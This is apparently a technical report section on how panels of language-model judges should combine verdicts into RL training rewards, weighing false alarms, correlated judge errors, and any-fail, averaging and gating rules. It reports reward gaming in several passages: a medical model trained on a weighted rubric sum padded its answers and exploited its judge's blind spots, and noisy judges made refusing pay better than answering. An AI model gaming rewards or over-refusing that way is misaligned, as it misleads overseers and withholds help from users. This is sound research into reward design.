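When violations are rare, a judge's alarm is often false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses have a wrong dose. The judge catches 80 of them but also fails 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only 80 of its 575 alarms, or 14%, are right. The table shows how this percentage changes with the share of violations, and how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm to make acting on a lone alarm worthwhile.

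| Responses that break the constraint | Alarms that are right, α = 5% | Alarms that are right, α = 1% | Minimum cost ratio, α = 5% | Minimum cost ratio, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 7.4% | 62 | 12 |
| 1% | 13.9% | 44.7% | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 45.7% | 80.8% | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 80.0% | 95.2% | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The whole panel has the same problem. Suppose there are ten constraints and 1% of responses break each one, independently of the others. The any-fail rule at α = 5% then fails 45% of all responses, and only 19% of those broke a constraint.

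The inequality also implies that one alarm should remove a response's whole reward only if a single violation spoils the response, whatever its other merits. A reply that recommends twice the safe dose meets this condition, because nothing else in it can make up for the danger. If an otherwise sound reply has one sentence in the wrong language, rewarding it does little harm, so C_M is small and the alarm doesn't meet the threshold.

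Acting on a single alarm is also harder to justify when violations are rare. At a violation rate of 1% and α = 5%, a miss has to be at least 6.2 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to accept for an overdose and much harder for a mild product promotion. Since C_M differs between constraints, a developer may have good reason to act on a lone alarm from the dosage judge but not on one from the promotion judge.

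Violations also have to be common for one failure to be enough, and successful training makes them rarer. If 20% of the model's early replies give a wrong dose, 80% of the dosage judge's alarms are right. Once training has brought wrong doses down to 1%, only 14% of its alarms are right, although the judge hasn't changed. Böttcher and colleagues similarly favour requiring both of two tests to be positive when prevalence is low, because most errors are then false positives, and acting on either when prevalence is high, because most errors are then misses.

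Finally, α has to be small. The inequality doesn't include the number of judges, because each new constraint adds real violations to catch as well as false alarms. But the number of judges affects C_F, since false alarms do more damage in training when good answers already fail often. More groups get no reward, and refusing can earn more than answering. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one judge may therefore be too high for each of ten. To fail no more than 5% of compliant responses, ten independent judges need rates of about 0.5% each.

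### Confirming an alarm

Doctors often confirm a positive result for a rare condition with a second test. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) describes this as standard practice for HIV and hepatitis B and C. The doctor diagnoses the infection only if both tests are positive. The recommended procedure for HIV requires two or three positive tests, depending on how common the infection is.

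Requiring two positive tests was also modelled for COVID-19. A rapid test detected 70% of infections and correctly cleared 97% of healthy people, while a laboratory PCR test detected 90% and cleared 98%. Requiring both to be positive correctly cleared 99.94% of healthy people but detected only 63% of infections. Among 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, false positives fell from 2,400 with the rapid test alone to 48, while infections found fell from 14,000 to 12,600. With only 50 people infected, false positives fell from about 3,000 to 60, and infections found fell from 35 to about 32.

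A reward rule can require a second judge to confirm any failure, then withhold the reward after one confirmed failure on any constraint. For example, if the first dosage judge passes the response, the dose counts as correct. If it objects, a second dosage judge checks the response, and the dose counts as wrong only if both object. Biostatisticians have studied similar combinations of "and" and "or", which *Combining biomarkers to detect disease with application to prostate cancer* calls "logic rules".

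If α_i and α_i′ are the false-alarm rates of the first and second judges of constraint i, and all errors are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is

$$A = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-\alpha_i\,\alpha_i'\bigr)$$

If two judges each wrongly flag 5% of compliant responses and their errors are independent, requiring both to flag a violation lowers each constraint's false-alarm rate to 0.25%. Ten constraints together then fail about 2.5% of compliant responses, instead of about 40% with one judge per constraint. Requiring agreement also means catching fewer violations. If the first judge misses 20% of violations and the second misses 10%, they jointly catch 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, compared with 80% for the first judge alone.

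| Ten constraints | One judge each | Alarms confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant responses failed | 40.1% | 2.5% |
| Wrong doses passed | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Youden's index for doses | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Advantage gap, if half the responses comply and half break one constraint | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Failed responses that broke a constraint, if 1% break each | 19% | 76% |

The share of wrong doses that earn the reward more than doubles. About half of that increase comes from losing the other nine judges' false alarms, which had accidentally kept some wrong doses from earning it. The dosage check's own miss rate rises from 20% to 28%.

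Confirming failures takes few extra verdicts. Ten first judges raise an average of 0.5 false alarms on a compliant response, so the panel needs about 10.5 verdicts instead of 10. In the model by Pokharel and colleagues, only 3,034 of 100,000 people needed the PCR test when 50 were infected. A developer can therefore use a slower and more accurate model as the second judge.

For some constraints, one judge should still be able to veto a response. Suppose every violating response breaks just one constraint. At the error rates in the table, acting on unconfirmed alarms for all ten constraints does less total harm only if a miss is more than 2.5 × (1 − π)/π times as harmful as a false alarm, where π is now the share of responses that break any constraint. That threshold is about 23 if one response in ten breaks a constraint, and about 250 if one in a hundred does. Missing a potentially fatal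 dose might be that harmful. The developer could then let the dosage judge act alone and confirm alarms on the other nine constraints.

### When the second judge makes the same mistake

Confirmation works only if the second judge can pass answers that the first wrongly flagged. If both privacy judges flag every mention of a relative's illness, the second verdict changes nothing on that topic. Yue and Vance had this problem with their jury, whose members came from different laboratories but flagged the same answers about former capitals.

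Repeating a medical test has the same weakness. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe and colleagues analyse 1,309 patients with symptoms who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time, and 63 of those tested positive again. Requiring two positives therefore halved the false positives, whereas independent errors, which the simple formula assumes, would have cut them by more than 90%, to about 11. It also reduced the number of cancers detected from nine out of ten to eight.

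If ρ is the correlation between two judges' false alarms, the chance that both wrongly fail a compliant response is

$$\alpha_1\alpha_2+\rho\sqrt{\alpha_1(1-\alpha_1)\,\alpha_2(1-\alpha_2)}$$

The table applies this to ten confirmed constraints, with the same correlation between the two judges' errors on violating responses. It assumes that errors on different constraints remain independent.

| Correlation | False alarms left per constraint | Compliant responses failed | Violations caught per constraint |
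|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 72% |
| 0.07 | 0.6% | 5.7% | 73% |
| 0.21 | 1.2% | 11.8% | 75% |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 19.1% | 77% |
| 0.56 | 2.9% | 25.6% | 79% |

Even a modest correlation of 0.21 makes the combined false-alarm rate almost five times as high as under independence. The correlation also leads the second judge to overturn fewer correct alarms, so sensitivity recovers a little. At every correlation in the table, far fewer compliant responses fail with confirmation than the 40% that fail under the unconfirmed panel.

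The non-zero correlations in the table come from two studies of language-model judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. To express this as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, in which n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation:

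$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

By this formula, the nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation the figure can never exceed 2.6, however many judges are added. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, barely above its best member's 71.8%.

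Many of the items were ambiguous, and the "correct" label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors were defensible readings. But the effective number was also 2.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark in which judges pick the better of two responses.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) also used RewardBench. Their ten judges were five small open models, each with two styles of prompt. The average error correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. They warn that this number describes how much the panel's average varies and doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace the panel. For the same reason, 3.5 is not the right number of judges to use in the product formula.

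Better judges did not make more independent errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. On a set of safety comparisons, the correlation was 0.60. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, but choosing models of different strength helped. The average correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07. *STRIVE* (2026), which tests judgements of plausibility, found a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.49 among its stronger judges and 0.27 between stronger and weaker ones.

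A small model may be a useful second judge, but it makes more mistakes than a larger one. The small models in the study by Hossain and colleagues chose correctly only about two thirds of the time on RewardBench. A second judge that weak could overturn many correct alarms.

These studies pool all of a judge's errors, and most of their tasks ask for a comparison or a classification rather than whether one response follows one rule. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closer to that case. It examined 92 wrong verdicts by the decision model Jev Noul on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, each with a list of criteria. Three language-model judges repeated 55.8% of the wrong verdicts, compared with a baseline of 27.5%. If a second judge repeated false alarms that often, requiring it to confirm each failure would reduce a 5% false-alarm rate per constraint to 2.8%. With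 ten constraints, about 25% of compliant responses would still fail.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports more hopeful results. It tested four judges by rewording safety policies without changing their meaning and recording which verdicts changed. For every pair of judges, the items on which both changed their verdict were less than a fifth of those on which at least one did. The paper treats this as approximate independence, but an overlap that small can still be well above chance. If each judge changed its verdict on 10% of items, an overlap of one fifth would mean that both changed on about 3.3% of items, more than three times the 1% expected if they were independent.

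More sophisticated voting rules don't solve the problem. Kohli found that the panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than nine independent judges with the same error rates would be. Weighting judges by accuracy and estimating their error patterns closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers. In theory, the likelihood-ratio test can account for dependence between judges. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends Chair and Varshney's rule to do this, but the extension needs the correlations within every pair, trio and larger set of judges. Ten judges have 1,013 such correlations for compliant responses and as many again for violating ones, far too many to estimate from a few hundred labelled examples.

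A second judge that uses a different kind of evidence can help more than another opinion. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven language models vote on whether each of 3,241 programs was correct, then replaced one vote with the result of running about a fifth of the program's tests. A single vote can change the outcome only when the panel splits four to three, which happened for 16.2% of programs. Running the tests only in those cases, and replacing a vote on the majority side, raised overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. The test results alone were more accurate, at 87.6%.

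The tests' errors correlated with the judges' errors (0.31) at least as strongly as the judges' errors did with one another (0.28). The tests helped partly because they never rejected a correct program, whereas the models often did. The tests could not make this mistake because Shu counted a program as correct if it passed the full set of tests. Still, a second judge that never rejected correct work would cancel every false alarm, but it would also let through any violation that its tests don't cover.

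## Comparing the any-fail rule with averaging and gating

Requiring a second judge to confirm each failure works only if the two judges make different mistakes. A developer can instead change how much one failure lowers the reward. Averaging gives a response credit for every constraint that a judge passes, so if one of ten judges fails the response, it loses a tenth of the reward. Gating falls between averaging and the any-fail rule, because only certain failures cancel the whole reward or, in some designs, just the credit for criteria that depend on the failed one.

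### Signal and noise

Take ten judges with α = 5%, β = 20% and independent errors. To see how well a rule separates compliant responses from those that break one constraint, divide the gap between their average rewards by the typical spread within each kind:

$$d=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_v}{\sqrt{(s_c^2+s_v^2)/2}}$$

Here μ_c and μ_v are the average rewards of compliant and violating responses, and s_c² and s_v² are the variances. Under the any-fail rule, the average rewards are 0.599 and 0.126 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.419, so d is 1.13. Under averaging, the average rewards are 0.95 and 0.875 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.073, so d is 1.03. The any-fail rule makes the gap between the average rewards about six times as wide, but it also makes the standard deviation nearly six times as large.

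GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the gap cancels out. If half the responses comply and half break one constraint, the average advantage gap is 0.98 under the any-fail rule and 0.91 under averaging. The table gives d for other comparisons, again assuming that refusals fail each judge 0.5% of the time.

| Comparison, ten judges | Any-fail | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant and one violation | 1.13 | 1.03 |
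| Compliant and two violations | 1.57 | 1.96 |
| One violation and two violations | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Refusal and good answer | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Averaging is much better than the any-fail rule at ranking flawed responses against each other, which matters on hard prompts where no response complies. The two rules hardly differ on refusals, and both favour them. If the privacy judge fails every real answer on a topic and the other nine judges make no errors, answers average 0.9 and a refusal scores 1. In a group of seven answers and one refusal, normalisation gives each answer an advantage of −0.38 and the refusal +2.65, the same as under the any-fail rule.

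The any-fail rule compares better with averaging when the judges are more accurate. With α = 1%, d is 2.10 for any-fail and 1.89 for averaging. Averaging is slightly ahead with α = 10% (0.72 against 0.70) and with twenty judges at α = 5% (0.75 against 0.73).

Overlapping errors change the comparison far more. Suppose the judges' false alarms all fall on the same 5% of responses, while the dosage judge's misses remain independent. The any-fail rule then wrongly fails only 5% of compliant responses, and its d for a wrong dose rises to 2.40. Under averaging, d falls to 0.36, because a response that sets off every judge scores close to zero and the errors no longer cancel. Real panels fall between these extremes, but averaging may not remove the noise when the judges share a model.

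### Adding the verdict to another reward

The size of the panel's gap matters again when developers add the verdict to another reward, such as a helpfulness score, because it determines how much helpfulness the verdict can outweigh. Glaese and colleagues and Mu and colleagues combined rewards this way. The table also includes a reward that starts at 1 and loses a point for every alarm.

| Ten judges, α = 5%, β = 20% | Any-fail | Averaging | One point off per alarm |
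|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, good answer | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Average reward, refusal | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Average reward, answer with one violation | 0.13 | 0.875 | −0.25 |
| Extra helpfulness needed for answering to pay | 0.35 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Cost of a violation | 0.47 | 0.075 | 0.75 |

Under the any-fail rule, a good answer must receive at least 0.35 more reward than a refusal from the helpfulness score to make up for false alarms. Averaging reduces this margin to 0.045. If a refusal receives a fixed reward of 0.5, the any-fail rule makes a good answer no better than a refusal once there are 14 judges. Averaging avoids this because a good answer receives 0.95 regardless of the number of judges.

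Summed penalties have the same fault as the any-fail rule, and it grows without limit as judges are added. With ten judges, a good answer's reward averages only 0.5. With twenty, false alarms lower its average reward by 0.90 more than they lower a refusal's, compared with 0.55 under the any-fail rule. Dividing the sum by the number of judges turns it into an average. If the total includes no other reward, this division changes nothing in GRPO, because the same judges score every response to a prompt and normalisation cancels the scale.

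Averaging reduces the penalty for real violations as well as for false alarms. A violation lowers the reward by only 0.075, so a reply with a wrong dose earns more than one without the error if it scores 0.1 higher for helpfulness. Multiplying the average by a larger weight increases both penalties.

Averaging also reduces the influence of a helpfulness judge on the panel. Suppose this judge fails 5% of good answers and passes 20% of needless refusals, and the panel also has n judges that look only for violations. With equal weights, answering has the higher average reward only if 0.045n is less than 0.75, so refusing has the higher average reward once there are 17 violation judges. Under the any-fail rule, the helpfulness judge can veto a refusal, which keeps answering ahead with up to 33 violation judges. A developer who averages should therefore give the helpfulness judge a weight that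 grows with the number of violation judges.

### Strict rewards for following instructions

In the most direct comparison of the two rules, He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick with three rewards: all-or-nothing, the share of criteria passed, and a hybrid that weighted the two equally. Their benchmark score is the percentage of responses that pass every criterion.

| Training reward | Complex requests | Instructions from earlier turns | System-prompt instructions | Reported average |
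|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Share of criteria passed | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The strict reward has the best average, but partial credit did better on instructions from earlier turns. On complex requests, the model trained with partial credit scored well below the starting model. The hybrid's reported average is 55.7, but its three scores average 52.8. Its first score is also listed as 55.7, which suggests a copying error, and a first score of 64.3 would give the reported average. He and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and the scores have no error bars.

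The judge was a version of Llama 4 Maverick fine-tuned on human verdicts, which raised its F1 score against human labels from 0.515 to 0.728. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, so it can't be converted into α and β. A second model wrote the criteria for the training prompts, and these were also imperfect, matching human-written lists with an F1 of 0.790. A criterion that the user never asked for acts like a judge with a high false-alarm rate, and under the strict reward it can make a good answer fail.

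The strict reward still performed best, and He and colleagues point out that it matches how the benchmark counts success. They also suggest that partial credit makes the reward more sensitive to the verifier's noise. That effect would be small if the errors were independent, but one model gave all the verdicts, so shared errors could have made averaging noisier. The starting model already satisfied every criterion on about half the benchmark prompts. If the training prompts were similarly difficult, most groups would have contained some rewarded responses.

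### Partial credit in medical advice

Partial credit can do serious damage when the list of criteria leaves out what makes an answer good. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions, each with a list of typically 20 to 30 criteria. A smaller commercial model, Doubao-mini, judged the responses during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the trained models in two ways. "Coverage" is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on criteria physicians wrote that were never used in training, such as whether the reply clearly states an emergency referral.

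| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate verdicts | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the same list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Whole list as one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

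The weighted sum raised coverage and halved appropriateness. Responses grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss.

Changes to the untrained model's answers show why the sum encouraged padding. On 300 cases, naming an item from the list without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points. When the criteria were grouped, naming an item without discussing it no longer raised the reward.

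In a weighted sum, each criterion pays its share of the total weight, whatever the rest of the answer is like. In a group that must hold together, raising the chance of satisfying criterion i changes the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j\ne i}p_j$$

Here W_k is the group's weight, W is the total weight, and p_j is the chance that the response satisfies each other criterion in the group. In a group of ten, satisfying the tenth criterion adds, on average, 63% of the group's weight if the other nine each hold with probability 0.95, but only 0.2% if that probability is 0.5. Scattered improvements to a poor answer therefore earn almost no reward. When separate judges check the criteria, false alarms reduce the gain in the same way, since p_j would also be 0.95 for a perfect answer if each judge wrongly failed one in twenty.

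But in the experiment, the judge read each group's criteria together and returned one verdict, so there were no separate verdicts to multiply. Each group had a single false-alarm rate, which may differ from the one the product formula gives. The best results also didn't depend on strictness, since giving each group partial credit did about as well as ProRubric, and so did giving the whole list one overall score. None of these methods rewards each criterion separately. All of them made the model's responses less appropriate than before training, partly because the groups' scores were still added together, which rewarded extra material.

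Treating the whole list as one group comes closest to the any-fail rule. This approach matched ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage, and in 63–66% of its sets of eight responses, all eight received the same reward.

The size of the measured damage depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, with a balanced F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.65. Under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. Doubao-lite passed the untrained model's answer on 27.5% of the physician criteria where DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. After training with the weighted sum, that share rose to 44–46%. If DeepSeek's verdicts are closer to the truth, training produced answers with faults that this family of judges tends to miss.

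Adding a criterion to a weighted sum can help even when its judge is often wrong. In one further run, adding a single criterion for answering the question and staying in scope raised the weighted sum's appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. The training judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on that criterion, and 52% of those failures were unwarranted in a checked sample. Under an any-fail rule, this judge alone would have wrongly withheld the reward from more than a quarter of all answers.

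On a separate set of general appropriateness criteria, the model trained with the weighted sum lost 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but gained 16.0 in writing. ProRubric did better in all four domains, with changes of −15.6, −3.7, −0.3 and +24.3 points.

### Hard and soft gates

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but lets criteria depend on one another. For example, credit for using evidence well should count for little if the evidence is false. A language model mapped these dependencies for each prompt before training. Under "hard gating", a failed prerequisite cancels the credit or penalty of the criteria that depend on it. This is much milder than the any-fail rule, because the other criteria still count toward the reward.

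Their own method, GEAR, reduces the dependent credit gradually. If p_i is the judge's probability that criterion i holds, the adjusted value is

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\bigl(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

The product covers the criteria that criterion i depends on. The factor λ sets how much credit criterion i keeps if a prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if criterion i makes no sense without the prerequisite.

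Suppose a response has a 0.9 probability of using evidence well, and the judge scores factual accuracy, a strong prerequisite for that criterion, at 0.45. A hard gate with a cut-off of 0.5 removes all the evidence credit, while GEAR's soft gate leaves 0.50. If the judge had scored accuracy at 0.55, the hard gate would leave 0.90 and GEAR 0.58. A small judging error near the cut-off can therefore change the credit by the criterion's full value under the hard gate, but only slightly under the soft one.

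Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks, with three runs for each reward. Qwen3-8B judged the criteria during training, and Qwen3-32B graded the results. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.0 across the three benchmarks with hard gating, 66.4 with a flat sum and 72.6 with GEAR. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.1, 66.6 and 73.9, respectively.

In 300 cases labelled by people, GEAR kept 65% of the credit that dependent criteria had properly earned, while hard gating kept 23%. Lv and colleagues attribute hard gating's weakness to noisy judgements. GEAR's performance also depended on its map of dependencies between criteria. On the medical benchmark, it scored 62.9 with the real map, but a randomly rewired map lowered its score to 55.8, slightly below the flat sum's 56.7.

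Developers can get part of this benefit with an ordinary sum by writing each dependency into the text of the criterion. Doing so raised the average across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs, people preferred GEAR's response to the flat sum's 73% of the time, excluding ties.

The gate in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* cancels the reward when an essential criterion fails, so it depends more on the judge. After training, the judge was right on 95.0% of criteria and got every criterion right for 87.3% of responses, which had 3.15 criteria on average. If its errors were independent, the second figure would be about 85%. Before training, the judge was right on 71.7% of criteria and got every criterion right for 51.9% of responses, compared with 35% if errors were independent, so the weaker judge's errors clustered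 much more. Models trained with the full method beat models rewarded only for correct final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points across three training sets. The method also changed the criteria and how it scored them, so it is unknown how much of that gain came from the gate.

### Other ways to give partial credit

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) presents the case for averaging as a trade-off between bias and variance. If errors on the K criteria are independent, judge error contributes at most 1/(4K) to the variance of the average. But averaging gives nearly full credit to a response that breaks one of ten constraints, which biases the reward if only full compliance should count.

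Their theory measures the squared distance between the update a reward produces and the ideal update, in which compliant responses earn 1 and all others 0. For ten judges at the usual error rates, the reward's squared error under averaging is 0.007 for compliant responses and 0.77 for those with one violation. Under the any-fail rule, the errors are 0.40 and 0.13, so it has the lower average error when both kinds of response are equally common. However, GRPO removes the bias shared by all responses to a prompt, which is why the two rules had such similar results in the first comparison.

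Dash and colleagues compared averaging with a single verdict on the whole response. They trained Cohere's Command R7B on prompts with automatically checkable instructions and tested it on the benchmark IFEval, where it scored 73.9% before training. With the smaller of two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, averaging reached 84.2% and the single verdict 80.8%. Averaging lost its lead with the larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reaching 85.0% against 85.6% for the single verdict.

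Averaging worked well here even with inaccurate judges. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly failed 12.7% of satisfied constraints and passed 28.3% of broken ones. In a shorter set of runs, training with this judge and a list of the true constraints reached 85.9%, close to the 87.2% with exact checks. With a list written by another model, the score was 82.4%, so errors in the list lowered the score more than errors by the judge. Most of those lists had five to eight items. If the judge also wrongly failed 12.7% of satisfied items on these lists, and its errors were independent, an any-fail rule would reward only 34–51% of compliant responses.

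For runs in which the model judged its own answers, Dash and colleagues used a compromise. A response that passed every item received a reward of 1, and any other response received the fraction of items it passed, multiplied by a constant. A constant of 0 gives the any-fail rule and 1 gives the average, so a developer can choose how much extra reward to give for passing every item.

Equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's "gain" as the difference between the judge's average score on responses that satisfy it and on those that don't. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain is Youden's index, J, so a criterion's effective weight in an average of K verdicts is J/K. A criterion that the judge can't assess has almost no influence, whatever its official weight. The any-fail rule has the same imbalance,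 since each criterion's influence is also multiplied by its own J.

Rescaling the scores to equalise the gains made rankings worse in five of six tests, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies that judge's noise. Keeping the judge's confidence, instead of reducing each score to pass or fail, had a much larger effect. On one dataset, averaging a Mistral-7B judge's raw scores ranked 75.3% of groups entirely correctly, while averaging its pass-or-fail verdicts ranked 31.4% correctly because those averages often tie. Fan and colleagues improved on the raw scores by capping how far any one criterion can separate two responses, which also limits the damage from a single confident false alarm.

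Both rules give every word of a response the same advantage. *Rubrics to Tokens* addresses this weakness by training a second model to predict which words each constraint concerns. It then adds a word-level advantage, at half weight, to the ordinary one, which can come from either the strict reward or the average. If a dosage judge fails a response, the words about the dose receive most of the extra penalty. If a privacy judge wrongly fails a response for mentioning a relative's illness, most of the extra penalty would fall on that mention. The rest of the answer would be penalized less, but the model could learn more quickly to leave out the illness.

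### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. He and colleagues counted a response as successful only if it passed every criterion, so a reward that gave credit for passing nine out of ten trained for a different goal. Lv and colleagues scored models by weighted rubric points, which favours rewards that preserve partial credit. The medical experiments used both a rubric score and separate physician criteria. The weighted sum improved the rubric score but halved the score on the physician criteria, so it would have looked successful if the researchers had reported only the rubric score.

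The judges also differed. He and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on thousands of human-labelled examples, while Lv and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model without such training and found that hard gating did worst. The results of Dash and colleagues also suggest that the judge's quality matters, since averaging did best only with the weaker judge. The three comparisons report different accuracy measures, or none for the training judge, so they don't show how accurate a judge must be for strict rewards to do better.

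The lists also differed in length. The benchmark of He and colleagues has six to ten criteria per prompt, while the medical lists were about three times as long. With 30 separate judges at α = 5%, an any-fail rule would reward only 21% of compliant responses. Grouping the criteria reduced the list to between two and five verdicts.

Finally, criteria differ in whether they depend on one another. In medical triage, correct advice on fluids can't make up for failing to send someone to hospital, so a rule that lets criteria compensate for each other misrepresents the task. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, using a random map to tie unrelated criteria together didn't help. A developer can require all the criteria for a single decision to pass together, add up the scores for the others, and keep a veto for violations serious enough to justify it.

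The benchmarks that He and colleagues, Lv and colleagues, and the ProRubric team used to compare rewards don't count needless refusals. Their criteria also mostly require the response to include certain content. For example, one criterion from He and colleagues requires the response to recommend five to eight hikes, so a refusal fails it. Such criteria penalize unhelpful responses as a helpfulness judge would, so the strict reward's success on these benchmarks is weak evidence about how it would perform with a panel that checks only for violations.

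## Measuring judges and setting their error rates before training

Strict, averaged and gated rewards all depend on the judges' error rates, which a developer can measure and adjust before training. The developer first sets a limit on false alarms for the whole panel, then divides it among the judges and tests them on labelled responses. If the panel can't meet the limit without missing too many violations, the developer repairs the panel.

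### Choosing a limit for the whole panel

The limit, A, is the highest acceptable combined false-alarm rate. It has to be low enough that answering pays better than refusing. If a refusal earns b and a share c of the model's answers comply, this requires

$$A < 1-\frac{b}{c}$$

With b = 0.5, the limit is 37.5% on topics where 80% of answers comply, but only 9% on topics where 55% do. The developer should therefore use the value of c for the hardest topics that the model is supposed to answer. If refusals go through the panel instead of earning a fixed amount, b is the share of needless refusals that pass. When b is 0.95 and c is 0.8, the formula gives a negative limit, so even 0% would be too high, and the developer needs to add a helpfulness judge to the panel first.

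False alarms also slow learning. By the 1/J rule of thumb, training takes about 5% more updates at A = 5%, 25% more at 20% and 67% more at 40%. Lowering A from 5% to 1% would save only about 4% of updates, but it would make every judge more lenient and require five times as many labelled answers to verify. A limit of 5% is a reasonable starting point for most panels.

### Dividing the limit equally

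If each of k judges has a false-alarm rate of at most A/k, the rates add up to no more than A, so the panel stays within the limit however the errors overlap. If the errors are independent, each judge can have a slightly higher rate:

$$\alpha = 1-(1-A)^{1/k}$$

Statisticians call the two versions the Bonferroni and Šidák corrections. For A = 5% and ten judges, they give 0.500% and 0.512%, so we have little reason to rely on independence. k is the number of verdicts, even if one model gives all of them. If lists of criteria vary in length, k should be the length of the longest list.

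A rate of 0.5% is hard to reach. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak rubric judge that wrongly rejected 6.8% of satisfied criteria in medicine and 4.4% in science, measured against the verdicts of a panel of frontier models. If ten independent judges had those error rates and all had to pass a response, they would fail 51% of compliant responses in medicine and 36% in science. Most judges will therefore have to require stronger evidence before failing a response, which will make them miss more violations.

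### Giving some judges a larger share

Many judges return a score, such as the probability of a violation, and fail a response when the score reaches a cut-off. Raising the cut-off lowers α and raises β. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of violations caught, 1 − β, against α for every cut-off. Failing no responses puts a judge at the bottom left, and failing all of them puts it at the top right. A perfect judge is at the top left, and one that guesses at random is on the diagonal.

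The slope of the curve is how many more percentage points of violations the judge catches for each extra percentage point of false alarms. It is usually steep at first, when the judge flags only obvious violations, and flattens as the cut-off falls.

Let π₀ be the share of responses that satisfy every constraint, π_j the share that break constraint j, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_{M,j} the cost of missing a violation of constraint j. When the false-alarm rates are small, the expected cost per response is approximately

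$$L=\pi_0\,C_F\sum_j \alpha_j+\sum_j \pi_j\,C_{M,j}\,\beta_j$$

Lowering one judge's cut-off slightly adds π₀C_F for each unit of α_j and saves π_jC_{M,j} for each unit of violations caught. The cost is lowest where the two balance, which is where the slope of the judge's ROC curve is

$$\frac{d(1-\beta_j)}{d\alpha_j}=\frac{\pi_0\,C_F}{\pi_j\,C_{M,j}}$$

For a single constraint, π₀ is 1 − π_j, and the condition is the one Provost and Fawcett derive for classifiers in general in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. In their example, negative cases outnumber positive ones by five to one. If both errors are equally bad, the best cut-off is where the slope is 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is where the slope is 1/5, so the classifier should raise many more alarms.

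If the developer has fixed A instead of C_F, the numerator is whatever number makes the false-alarm rates add up to A. Judges of common or dangerous violations then get flatter slopes and a larger share of A. Dividing A equally is best only if the judges have similar curves and the violations matter equally.

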